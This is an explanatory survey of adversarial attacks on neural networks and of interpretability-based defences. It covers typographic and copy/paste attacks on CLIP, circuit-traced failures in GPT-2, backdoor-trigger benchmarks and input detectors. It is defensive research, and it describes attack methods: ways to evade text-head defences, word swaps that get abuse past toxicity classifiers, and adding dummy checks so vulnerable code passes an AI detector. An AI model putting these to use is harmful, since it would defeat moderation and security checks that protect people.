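CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, matches images with text. One half of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half turns a caption into a list of the same length. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with captions such as "A photo of a dog", one for each class, and picks the caption whose list has the highest cosine similarity to the image's.

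In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied what activates individual units, or neurons, in CLIP. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responded to piggy banks and the string "$$$".

If a word activates the same neuron as an object, writing the word on a picture should have some of the effect of adding the object. The researchers first stuck handwritten labels on everyday items, which often changed the predicted class, and called this a typographic attack. To measure it, they printed a word at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet validation images and counted how often the target class became the model's first choice, excluding images the model had already put in that class. The table gives four of the results for a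 linear classifier that uses CLIP's activations.

| Target class | Added text | How they found the text | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Inspecting neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Trying class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Inspecting neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | Inspecting neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

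The words found by inspecting neurons were not consistently stronger than the one found by trying class names. However, "trash", "meow" and "$$$" are not class names, so trying class names could not have found them. The attack changes far more of the image than the 0.1 percent Sparse-RS needed, but anyone with pen and paper can carry it out.

Inspecting the model was only part of how typographic attacks were discovered. According to Goh and colleagues' list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. He proposed typographic attacks after the group discovered that the model was using text to classify images. Chelsea Voss then confirmed the effect by experiment. Studying the neurons helped the group explain why the attack worked and find other words to try.

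Later models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which added text lowered accuracy by 26 percent on average. It also reports that researchers have traced the effect in CLIP to attention heads in the later layers, which pass information about the text to the position that determines the output. *Dyslexify* (2025) uses an analysis of CLIP's internals to build a defence.

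Inspecting neurons by hand is slow, and Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) automated it in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. Switching neurons off gave misleading results, because later parts of the network compensate for the loss. When they replaced the output of every neuron in one layer with its average, CLIP still classified 52.3 percent of ImageNet images correctly. Accuracy fell to 29.6 percent when they prevented this compensation by removing only what those neurons contribute through the later attention heads.

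They therefore measured each neuron's contribution along that route. It was significant for fewer than 2 percent of images, and it pointed in nearly the same direction, r, each time. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so a program can write this direction as a sum of a few text directions:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + …,

where each t is the direction of a word or description and each γ is its weight. Many neurons turned out to combine unrelated things, such as ships and cars. If a neuron supports a car class but also responds to ships, adding ship-related objects to another picture may push the answer towards the car. Gandelsman and colleagues searched the descriptions for such overlaps and had an image generator produce pictures containing the misleading objects. They report that these pictures deceived CLIP at a significant rate. The program predicts which objects will mislead the model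 before it has tested a single altered image.

### Photographs that cause errors when pasted in

An optimised patch usually looks like noise, so a person who sees it learns little about the model. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, had an image generator make the patch instead. They changed the generator's internal activations, not the pixels, to find a patch that pushes many different images towards a chosen class wherever it appears:

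minimise the average of [loss for the target class] + [penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels].

The average covers many source images, positions and transformations of the patch. Because the generator has learned to draw realistic things, its patches tend to contain shapes that people can name. A patch that made a network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles.

The researchers had not yet tested their interpretation that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. The patch might instead have worked because of some detail that people overlook. To find out, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's classification changed from "bee" with 55 percent confidence to "fly" with 97 percent.

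They call this a copy/paste attack. It is a true prediction because the optimisation never used the photograph of the traffic light. But the published examples are favourable. For each attack, they tried up to ten natural objects on 50 images and showed the six images on which the chosen object had the largest effect. In one comparison, they looked for ways to make a network mistake Indian elephants for African ones. They found nothing useful with a method inspired by activation atlases, probably because the two classes share so many features.

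Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search:

1. Generate ten artificial patches that push one class towards another.
2. Run them and about 265,000 other images through the network, and record the activations just before the class scores.
3. Keep the 300 images whose activations are most similar to those of any artificial patch, leaving out images for which the target class is among the network's top ten answers.
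4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 pictures of the source class and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The program found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of, including three from the activation atlases. The researchers then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse. Pasting in cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and pasting in young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. These errors probably reflect what appeared together in the training photographs. Other errors, such as classifying pictures as fiddler crabs when red cars were pasted in, suggest that the network represents two unrelated things in much the same way.

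Only 6.9 percent of the 50,000 selected patches succeeded on at least half of the pictures. A control that used pieces cut from photographs of the target class did better, at 10.4 percent. The control's errors reveal less, however, because it is less surprising that a picture containing a piece of a carton is classified as a carton. The researchers also seem to have chosen and scored the patches on the same 50 pictures, which would bias the 6.9 percent figure upward.

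The method almost always failed between unrelated classes. In 100 attempts to get clothing, which often appears with people, classified as vehicles, traffic lights or street signs, only one of 1,000 patches reached the same level.

### Tracing a failure in a language model

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, combined a search with a study of circuits. Their model was GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. Given a phrase such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", it had to supply the last letter of the abbreviation. The procedure has four steps:

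1. **Define the task.** They built many three-word phrases from a list of nouns and measured the margin of the correct letter over the other capital letters.
2. **Find the circuit.** For each head, they replaced its activations with those from a phrase with a different third word. A large fall in the margin means that the head matters. Three heads stood out, labelled 10.10, 9.9 and 8.11, and they appear to copy the first letter of the third word.
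3. **Generate failures.** A gradient search changed the third word until the model gave the wrong letter. Words can't change by small amounts, so the search adjusts the list of numbers that stands for the word and repeatedly rounds it to the nearest real noun. The researchers collected 1,000 failures.
4. **Locate the fault.** They multiplied each head's output by the direction that raises the margin. A negative result means that the head pushes towards a wrong answer.

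Third words beginning with A were about six times as common among the failures as in the original phrases, and those beginning with S were about three times as common. For both letters, head 10.10 did the most harm, and its output pointed towards the letter Q.

The researchers found this weakness through the search, then explained it by inspecting the model. Knowing the circuit after step 2 had not been enough to predict the failures with A and S. These failures are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because replacing the third word can change the correct letter. Since only one word varied, the researchers could have tried every noun in the list instead of using gradients, although that quickly becomes impractical when several words can change.

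Still, a tester can check the explanation on new phrases. The model should fail more often on those whose third word begins with A or S, usually by answering Q, and it should fail on them less often when head 10.10 is off. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

A circuit may also leave out the part of the model that an attack exploits. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured how much of GPT-2 Small a circuit must include to reproduce the model's behaviour. The task was to work out which of two people a sentence should name next. The measure is

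faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) ÷ (full model's score − corrupted score),

where the score is the correct name's score minus the other's, and the corrupted score comes from running the model with the names swapped. If the full model scores 4, the corrupted run −4 and the circuit 2.8, faithfulness is 6.8 ÷ 8, or 85 percent.

A version of the model given ordinary further training needed 1,000 connections between components to reach 85 percent, but 16,000 of the 32,491 to reach 95 percent. After adversarial training, 2,000 were enough to reach 95 percent. A defender who inspects a small circuit in an ordinary model therefore sees most of its typical behaviour, but an attack may depend on connections outside that circuit.

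### An untested prediction about vulnerable code

*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, May 2026) proposes an attack based on a circuit in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. The researchers studied how the model classifies C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe, using 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions. The attention heads that differed most between the two groups focused more sharply when the code was safe. The researchers concluded that these heads detect signs of safety, such as a check that data fits in its allotted memory, and that the model classifies code as vulnerable when they detect none.

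They predict that an attacker could make the model call vulnerable code safe by adding safety checks that do nothing. They call this attack "Safety Mimicry" but did not test it.

Their ablations give some reason for doubt. The table covers only the functions that the model originally classified correctly, and shows the percentage it still classified correctly.

| Component removed | Vulnerable code | Safe code |
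|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Layer 11 | 6.0 | 64.9 |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6 | 94.1 |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5 | 95.1 |

Head 2 in layer 0 is one of the five supposed safety detectors. If the model calls code vulnerable when these heads don't activate, removing one should make safe code look vulnerable. Removing head 2 mostly had the opposite effect, and the model missed more than a third of the vulnerable functions. The 20 neurons also respond more to vulnerable code, so the model seems to detect some signs of danger directly, and adding useless safety checks might not hide those signs.

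To test this prediction, a tester could take new functions that the model correctly classifies as vulnerable, add an irrelevant safety check to each, and count how many the model now calls safe. As a control, the tester could add the same amount of other code that does nothing to the same functions. The results would support the proposed explanation only if the safety checks changed the model's answer to safe clearly more often than the control code did.

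### Whether automated search makes inspection unnecessary

Automated search can find failures without any understanding of the model, and it is faster than inspection if the aim is a long list of errors. Sparse attacks fool undefended ImageNet networks on nearly every image. Optimised patches work better than the hand-made ones from the activation atlases, and in the acronym study a gradient search found the weakness that studying the circuit had not revealed.

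A list of fifty changed pixels is hard to act on because it describes only one failure on one photograph. A general statement such as "written words can override the object" covers failures on many photographs, including future ones. A warehouse manager who knows this can keep printed labels out of the camera's view, and an engineer can check the next version of the model for the same fault. People can also disprove the statement by finding words that have no effect.

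Search can also find failures that people can describe, as the pasted photographs show. The disagreement is over whether studying a model's internals finds failures that a well-designed search would miss. A fair comparison would give two teams the same models, working hours and computing power. One team would study the internals and write down its predictions before running any attack, while the other would use only automated search. Both would state each failure as a rule, and a third group would test the rules on new inputs with controls. If the search team found every confirmed rule that the inspection team found, inspection would have helped explain the failures but found none that search missed.

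Nobody seems to have run this comparison. The closest is a benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by Casper, Li and colleagues (2023). They planted 12 backdoors in an image network. For instance, a smiley face made the network label an image "bullfrog", and a fork made it label an image "cicada". Nine methods then generated or selected pictures meant to reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people used the pictures to try to pick the right trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time.

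Pictures of what activates inner neurons helped people find the trigger less than pictures of what activates the output for the target class. The researchers suggest that many neurons together represent a trigger, and that pictures for single neurons include much that is unrelated to it. Feature-level attacks and the automated search for natural images were the best individual methods overall, but they helped people find the trigger no more than half the time. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods worked better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method worked for backdoors triggered by an overall visual style, such as wood grain.

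This favours search over inspecting single neurons, but the benchmark did not test circuits or sparse autoencoders. Every method also received the target class in advance, which a defender looking for unknown weaknesses would not have. Casper and colleagues had developed the leading methods themselves. They also caution that planted backdoors may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training.

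For now, a defender with limited time should probably search for attacks first, then inspect the components behind the most common failures to turn those failures into testable rules. Inspection is worth trying first when the possible changes are too varied to search, as when any object or word might appear in front of a camera. An attacker with the model's weights can also inspect the model to find attacks.

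## Repairing the weakness inside the model

Once a defender knows how a model fails, they can repair it through adversarial training or by editing it. Adversarial training requires only an attack to train against, but it changes all of the model's weights. Editing switches off only the components that cause the failure, so it requires an explanation of the failure that is accurate enough to identify them.

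### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest J(θ, x + δ, y) for any permitted δ ].

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, x a training input, y its correct class and δ a change within the perturbation budget. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each input, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

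1. Take a batch of training inputs with their correct labels.
2. Run several steps of PGD against the model's current weights, altering each input within the budget.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs.
4. Go on to the next batch and build new attacks, because the weights have changed.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, traces the usual attack limit for CIFAR-10 images to the same work. Under this limit, an attack can change each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

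Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. Training with a one-step attack takes much less, but it can produce a model that withstands only that attack. When Elimadi trained a language model this way, its loss was 1.20 under the one-step attack and 24.70 under a ten-step attack.

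Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls a common trade-off. One robust network in its comparison correctly classifies 86.4 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and between 48 and 50 percent under the strongest attacks. Ilyas and colleagues reached 95.3 percent on unaltered images with ordinary training, but on a different network. *VanillaBench* (2026) warns that comparisons across architectures don't isolate the accuracy lost to adversarial training. A defender can measure that loss by training the same architecture on the same data with and without attacks.

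CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a best robust accuracy of 71.1 percent on CIFAR-10, measured at the standard budget with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. The true record is probably higher, because CodeSOTA lists only three models, while *VanillaBench* counts 98 in the main public collection for the same setting. Even so, after years of work on small pictures with ten classes, changes of 8 brightness steps still make good networks misclassify a substantial share of images.

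Some of the cost may not show up in the main accuracy figure. In September 2026, Elimadi gave copies of GPT-2 Small further training on the same text, with and without attacks. The attacked copies used a weighted loss,

loss = (1 − α) × loss on the original text + α × loss on the attacked text,

with α set to 0.2 or 0.5. On the task of choosing which of two people a sentence should name next, the most robust copy scored 99.4 percent and the ordinary one 99.6. But it became worse at a second task, completing a range of years with a later year. The score for this task is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the others, and it fell from 0.67 to 0.44. Across the copies, this score generally fell as robustness rose. A defender who tracked only the first task would have missed the loss.

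### Protection against other budgets

A linear model shows why training against one budget may not protect against another. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove that a linear classifier's answer can't change as long as

margin > ε × (sum of the absolute weights), if no input moves by more than ε, or

margin > ε × (Euclidean length of the weights), if the total Euclidean change is at most ε.

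Two hypothetical models each have a margin of 1. One has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 inputs, and the other has a weight of 0.5 on each of four inputs. The table shows how much the input must change to reach each model's decision boundary, assuming every input can change by up to 1.

| Measure of change | Spread weights | Concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (L∞) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
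| Euclidean change (L2) | 1 | 1 |
| Number of changed inputs (L0) | 10 | 2 |

The concentrated model withstands five times as large a change to every input, but an attacker can defeat it by changing far fewer inputs.

In deep networks, training against one kind of attack can give some protection against another. In tests from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a network trained against small changes to every pixel seemed to withstand 5 changed pixels much better than an undefended network did. With 20 changed pixels, however, it failed on nearly every image, while a network trained on sparse attacks still classified up to about a third correctly. A defender whose threat model includes several budgets should test each one separately, and may need to train on several kinds of attack.

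### Finding the heads that carry written text

Editing a model works best when a failure has a small, identifiable cause. *Dyslexify* edits CLIP to defend against the typographic attacks of the previous section, in which a written word makes CLIP misclassify the object in a picture. The versions of CLIP it edits are transformers that divide an image into patches. Attention heads move information from the patches to an extra position, the class token, whose final activations represent the whole image.

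The developers first looked for the layers where written text enters the class token. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each image in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. At every layer, they then trained two probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the class token's activations to test what information the layer contained. One probe predicted the object in the picture and the other predicted the written word.

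The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99 percent accuracy at the end. Most of the gains came directly after attention layers, so the developers looked for the cause among the attention heads.

To score the heads, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little or none. For each image they computed

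share of attention on text = attention from the class token to patches with text ÷ its attention to all patches,

and added up the shares. If a head gives 0.4 of its attention to patches, and 0.3 of that goes to patches with text, its share for that image is 0.75. A few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network.

A high score shows where a head's attention goes, but the head may still be harmless or useful. The developers therefore used the scores only to decide the order in which to test the heads:

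1. Start with the highest-scoring head and an empty set of heads to switch off.
2. Switch off this head together with those already in the set, and measure accuracy on images with and without added text.
3. If accuracy on the images with added text has not improved, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
4. If accuracy on ordinary images is now at least 1 percentage point below the original model's, stop without adding the head.
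5. Otherwise add the head to the set and go on to the next.

Switching off a head here means zeroing what it adds to the class token without changing its effects on the patches. The table gives accuracy in percent for five sizes of CLIP. For comparison, the developers also left the model unchanged and used separate software to find and blur the text in each image.

| Model | Heads switched off | Text added, original model | Text added, edited model | Text added, then blurred | Ordinary images, original model | Ordinary images, edited model |
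|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

The edit raised accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1 point. But blurring the text worked better at every size, and combining the two gave almost no further gain. Blurring takes extra computation for every image, while the edit is made once and adds none when the model runs. Still, a defender could get better protection here without knowing anything about the heads, which matters when judging the value of interpretability.

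The developers also compared the edit with Defense-Prefix, which adds a trained token to CLIP's captions. They tested both on the L model, using three collections of photographs with words on sticky notes. The edit scored higher on the first two, with 71.0 percent against 62.2 and 76.4 percent against 71.8, but lower on the third, with 60.6 percent against 82.8. The first collection has 1,000 images, while the other two have only 110 and 180.

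### Skin lesions

The same method worked on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. The developers chose the heads using one image collection, ISIC2019, and tested the edited model on it and three others. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Images | Original model, no text | Original model, text added | Edited model, text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 | 55.2 | 70.9 |
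| Melanoma | 84.1 | 62.1 | 81.4 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 | 19.7 | 26.5 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 | 19.5 | 24.4 |

The edit recovered 19.3 of the 22 points lost on the melanoma images, but only 4.9 of about 16 on HAM10k. It did little harm to ordinary diagnosis, since accuracy on images without text fell by 0.3 points on ISIC2019 and rose on the other three collections. The last two collections require the model to choose among seven or eight diagnoses, and the original model's accuracy on them is too low for clinical use.

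### Faster and more selective editing

Attention alone can mislead, since a head may give a patch a lot of attention without passing on anything about the text. In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, added a measure of what each head passes on. For a given direction in the head's output, each patch scores

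attention to the patch × (its strength along the direction − the attention-weighted average strength).

If a patch gets 0.3 of the attention and has a strength of 2, and the average strength is 1, it scores 0.3. A patch with the same attention but average strength scores 0. The method tries many random directions and selects the heads whose positive scores fall mostly on text. It needs no class labels and takes less than a minute per model. *Dyslexify* takes one to seven hours on its full set of images, although a smaller set would also work.

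*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from the same group, uses a version of the sparse autoencoder to learn a separate dictionary of features for each head. The method then collects the images that activate each feature most. If the images are all of Siamese cats, the feature probably represents an object. If they show unrelated things with writing on them, it probably represents text. A clarity score measures how similar the images are, and the method switches off the heads with the lowest scores.

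The defender can also decide for each image whether to switch off an attention head. They first measure the average size of the head's contribution to the class token on images without text, then switch the head off only when its contribution exceeds that average by a chosen number of standard deviations.

The table gives average accuracy in percent for five CLIP models. For Dyslexify, it shows the range across the original results and the group's two reruns.

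| Method | Ordinary images | Photographs with notes | Images with generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 70.1 |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.0–81.3 | 66.1–68.5 | 71.4–72.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, July | 81.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, November, clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 75.3 |
| The same, deciding for each image | 81.4 | 67.7 | 74.8 |

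Deciding for each image reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy on the largest model from 3.3 points to 0.4. On these two tests, the July method's random directions gave a slightly stronger defence than the dictionaries. The advantage of the dictionaries is that the clarity score works without class labels or images with added text.

A control shows that the choice of heads matters in CLIP. In the November paper, Liu and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of heads in each model, all the same size as the set chosen by clarity score. Depending on the model, the average change in accuracy on images with text ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points.

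### What the edited model loses and what it still misses

A CLIP model without its text heads is worse at reading. *Dyslexify* lowered accuracy on a word recognition test by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of candidate words. This makes the method unsuitable for software that reads medicine labels or road signs.

The edit also protects only the class token. Many vision-language models pass the activations of every patch to a language model, so the text can still affect the answer through those activations. The July and November methods therefore remove the selected heads' output at every position in these models, but this helps little. With the July method, average accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in Qwen and Gemma models and by at most 0.2 points in two InternVL models. In one comparison from November, switching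 off random heads worked about as well as switching off the selected ones on the easy and medium questions. On the hard ones, switching off the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166.

These tests also don't involve an attacker who knows about the edit. *Dyslexify* describes such a test as "not feasible", because nobody can follow a gradient to a better piece of text. But an attacker could instead search at random, as Sparse-RS does with pixels, by trying different words, sizes, fonts and positions.

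The November paper suggests that an attacker might get around the defence with extreme warping, handwriting, very low contrast, or text that acts through heads the method left on. Changing only the wording or the font probably wouldn't help much, since scrambled letters and real words ranked the heads in a similar order. If the defence decides separately for each image whether to turn heads off, an attacker could also try to keep each head's contribution just below the threshold.

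### Vulnerable heads in toxicity classifiers

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for similar weaknesses in classifiers that flag toxic text. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups. They used gradients to replace words until the classifiers failed. In one example, changing "observations" to "terms" in an insult made a classifier label it harmless.

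Researchers switched off each of a classifier's 144 attention heads in turn and measured the loss on the attacked texts. They counted a head as vulnerable if switching it off lowered the loss. In RoBERTa on the Jigsaw dataset, switching off a single head restored the correct answer for about 70 percent of the successful attacks. Switching off heads chosen using half of the attacked texts worked about equally well on the other half.

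The next table compares three defenses: switching off two heads, a one-step form of adversarial training, and adding attacked texts to the training data. Each cell gives accuracy in percent on attacked texts, then on ordinary ones. The original classifiers scored almost zero on the attacked texts because the test contains only successful attacks.

| Classifier and data | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Attacked texts added |
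|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0 / 94.7 | 42.7 / 95.0 | 65.8 / 88.7 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1 / 93.9 | 69.0 / 94.9 | 59.1 / 83.6 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1 / 81.4 | 35.0 / 83.2 | 45.3 / 82.9 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8 / 85.5 | 38.7 / 86.9 | 58.9 / 86.5 |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to how the classifiers work. On Jigsaw, both classifiers rely heavily on one head, which the attack exploits. On ToxiGen, they use many heads, so switching off two has less effect and retraining works better. This explanation is plausible but is based on four classifiers. The adversarial training was also unstable on Jigsaw. BERT's accuracy on attacked texts fell from 42.7 to 10.9 percent after one more pass through the data, and the table shows results from the best pass.

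The small loss of accuracy on unattacked comments is misleading, because only 7.9 percent of the Jigsaw test comments are toxic and the vulnerable head is also the one that best detects toxicity. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga raised the toxic share to 90 percent, switching off two heads in RoBERTa lowered accuracy on unattacked comments by 36.9 points.

Most of the attacked Jigsaw comments were harmless, so most successful attacks probably made a harmless comment look toxic. Weakening the toxicity detector reverses that error, but it could also make toxic comments more likely to look harmless. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter wants that second error, so a moderation team should measure recovery separately for toxic and harmless comments.

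An evaluation of the repair should also measure recovery for each group of people mentioned in the comments, because an average can hide groups that the repair barely protects. In BERT on Jigsaw, switching off two heads raised accuracy on attacked comments by 49.7 points for those mentioning Black people, 57.5 for White people and 90.0 for Hindus. The figure for Hindus and several other extreme figures each come from fewer than 30 comments. On ToxiGen, the gains ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for those about Native Americans. Those samples are small too, with about 700 attacked statements per classifier across 13 groups.

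### Whether a more interpretable model is more robust

Instead of repairing a model after studying it, a developer could train it to be easier to interpret and hope that it also becomes more robust. One way is gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss + λ × (sum of the squared entries of the loss's gradient with respect to the inputs).

A small change to the input with Euclidean size ε can raise the loss by about ε times the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. If that length is 2, a change of size 0.1 can raise the loss by about 0.2. Halving the length halves the possible increase, at least for changes small enough for the gradient to give an accurate estimate.

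According to Elimadi, Ross and Doshi-Velez found in 2018 that this training made gradients easier for people to interpret and improved resistance to attacks built on other models. Those attacks don't use the defended model's gradients, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the improved resistance. Still, the penalty may have caused both improvements separately, without the easier gradients making the model more robust.

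*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, by Boopathy and others (2020), comes closer to testing the idea. It trains networks so that their explanations stay stable when an attacker alters the input, which can also make classification more robust. But a stable explanation isn't necessarily understandable. Training for stability already makes small changes less likely to alter how the network uses its input, which is much of what adversarial training does.

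Steunou and colleagues simplify part of the model by placing a fixed linear step before the classifier. This step reduces each image to a short list of numbers, each of which depends on only a few pixels. On MNIST digits and a two-class task built from CIFAR-10, this version lost accuracy more slowly under attack than one in which each number could depend on every pixel. The attacks limited either the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean size of the whole change. As the example with concentrated weights shows, relying on fewer pixels might make the model easier to attack by changing only a few pixels.

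Elimadi tested the reverse, whether adversarial training makes a language model easier to interpret. On the task of choosing the right name, the robust copy of GPT-2 Small activated 1,196 features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary copy. But to reproduce 70 percent of the model's behaviour, the robust copy's circuit needed 1,000 connections and the ordinary copy's only 512. At 85 percent they needed the same number. The advantage of adversarial training at 95 percent, described in the previous section, held for all four robust copies that passed the experiment's checks and for another pair trained on different text. These results come from one small model and mainly one task.

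Interpretability alone doesn't make a model robust. A linear model's weights show the effect of every input, yet FGSM easily fools such models. Some training methods improve both interpretability and robustness, but a defender has to measure robustness directly.

### Choosing a repair

| Situation | Repair to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can make small changes to many inputs, and no single component explains the failures. | Adversarial training with the budget from the threat model | Ordinary accuracy, secondary skills and other budgets |
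| An attacker can change a few pixels or table entries. | Adversarial training on sparse attacks, or a voting classifier if the defender needs a certificate | Random search as well as gradient attacks |
| Written words mislead an image classifier that has no need to read. | Blurring the text if there is time to process every image, otherwise switching off the text heads | Warped, faint and handwritten text |
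| Written words mislead a model that also has to read. | An edited copy for recognising objects and the original for reading | Whether an attacker can influence which copy's answer the system uses |
| A vision-language model uses every patch of the image. | Blurring the text or retraining, since switching off heads has gained little | Whether switching off random heads would do as well |
| The vulnerable head also does important ordinary work. | Retraining with attacked examples | Accuracy for each class and each group of people |
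| The defender can't retrain the model soon. | Switching off vulnerable components as a temporary measure | New attacks on the edited model |

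## Detecting altered inputs while the system runs

Even a repaired model will fail on some attacks, so a defender may also want to detect altered inputs as they arrive. A detector examines each input, or the model's response to it, and flags anything unusual. Detectors built on interpretability examine the response, because an altered image that looks normal must still change something inside the model.

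### Building and calibrating a detector

A typical detector takes six steps to build:

1. Run the model on clean inputs and on attacked ones, and record the attributions or activations.
2. Choose the signals that differ between the two groups, such as features that are more active on attacked inputs. Some detectors use no attacked inputs and learn only what clean ones look like.
3. Combine the signals into one number that is higher for suspicious inputs.
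4. Compute this number for other clean inputs, and set a threshold that only a chosen share of them, such as 2 percent, exceed.
5. Count the false alarms and missed attacks on new inputs.
6. Decide what happens after an alarm.

Testers set the threshold using clean data because nobody knows what future attacks will look like. Setting it well takes a lot of data. With 100 clean inputs, the two or three highest scores determine the threshold, so if the target false-alarm rate is 2 percent, the actual rate could easily be 1 or 5 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean inputs with no false alarms.

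Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-examined AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition. AmI strengthens the units that respond to parts of the face, such as the eyes, weakens the others, and raises an alarm if this changes the model's answer. With its default settings, AmI caught 19 percent of one kind of patch attack, although its developers had reported 97 percent. Ma and Ye could match the reported figures only by tuning one setting separately for almost every attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. Results also varied with the operating system and software library.

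The original tests included no clean inputs, so they could not reveal false alarms. Ma and Ye found a setting at which AmI caught all 1,320 altered faces that fooled the model. At that setting, it also raised an alarm for 4,948 of the 5,385 faces the model had classified correctly.

### Shapley-value fingerprints

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (November 2025), Sharma, Xue and colleagues built a detector of altered inputs for a model that labels network traffic from connected devices as malicious or harmless. For each input, they compute the Shapley values of its 39 entries, which measure how much each entry contributes to the model's output. They call the list of these values a fingerprint.

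An autoencoder, a network that compresses a list of numbers and then rebuilds it, learns to reproduce the fingerprints of unaltered traffic. It should do worse on unfamiliar ones. The detector raises an alarm when

the sum of (fingerprint value − rebuilt value)² over all entries > 0.02.

The threshold is the 99th percentile of the error on unaltered traffic. Suppose a fingerprint has only three values, (0.5, 0.3, 0), and the autoencoder returns (0.45, 0.35, 0.05). The error is 0.0075, so the detector raises no alarm. If an attack changes the fingerprint to (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and the autoencoder returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.1), the error is 0.13 and the detector raises an alarm.

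Sharma and colleagues took their data from CIC-IoT2023, a collection of traffic from 105 real devices under 33 kinds of network attack. They altered inputs with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, and compared their detector with a similar one that used adversarial training. The table gives errors per 10,000 inputs.

| Error | Fingerprint detector | Comparison detector |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on unaltered traffic | 45 | 265 |
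| Missed FGSM attacks | 52 | 1,023 |
| Missed PGD attacks | 0 | 790 |
| Missed DeepFool attacks | 96 | 3,351 |

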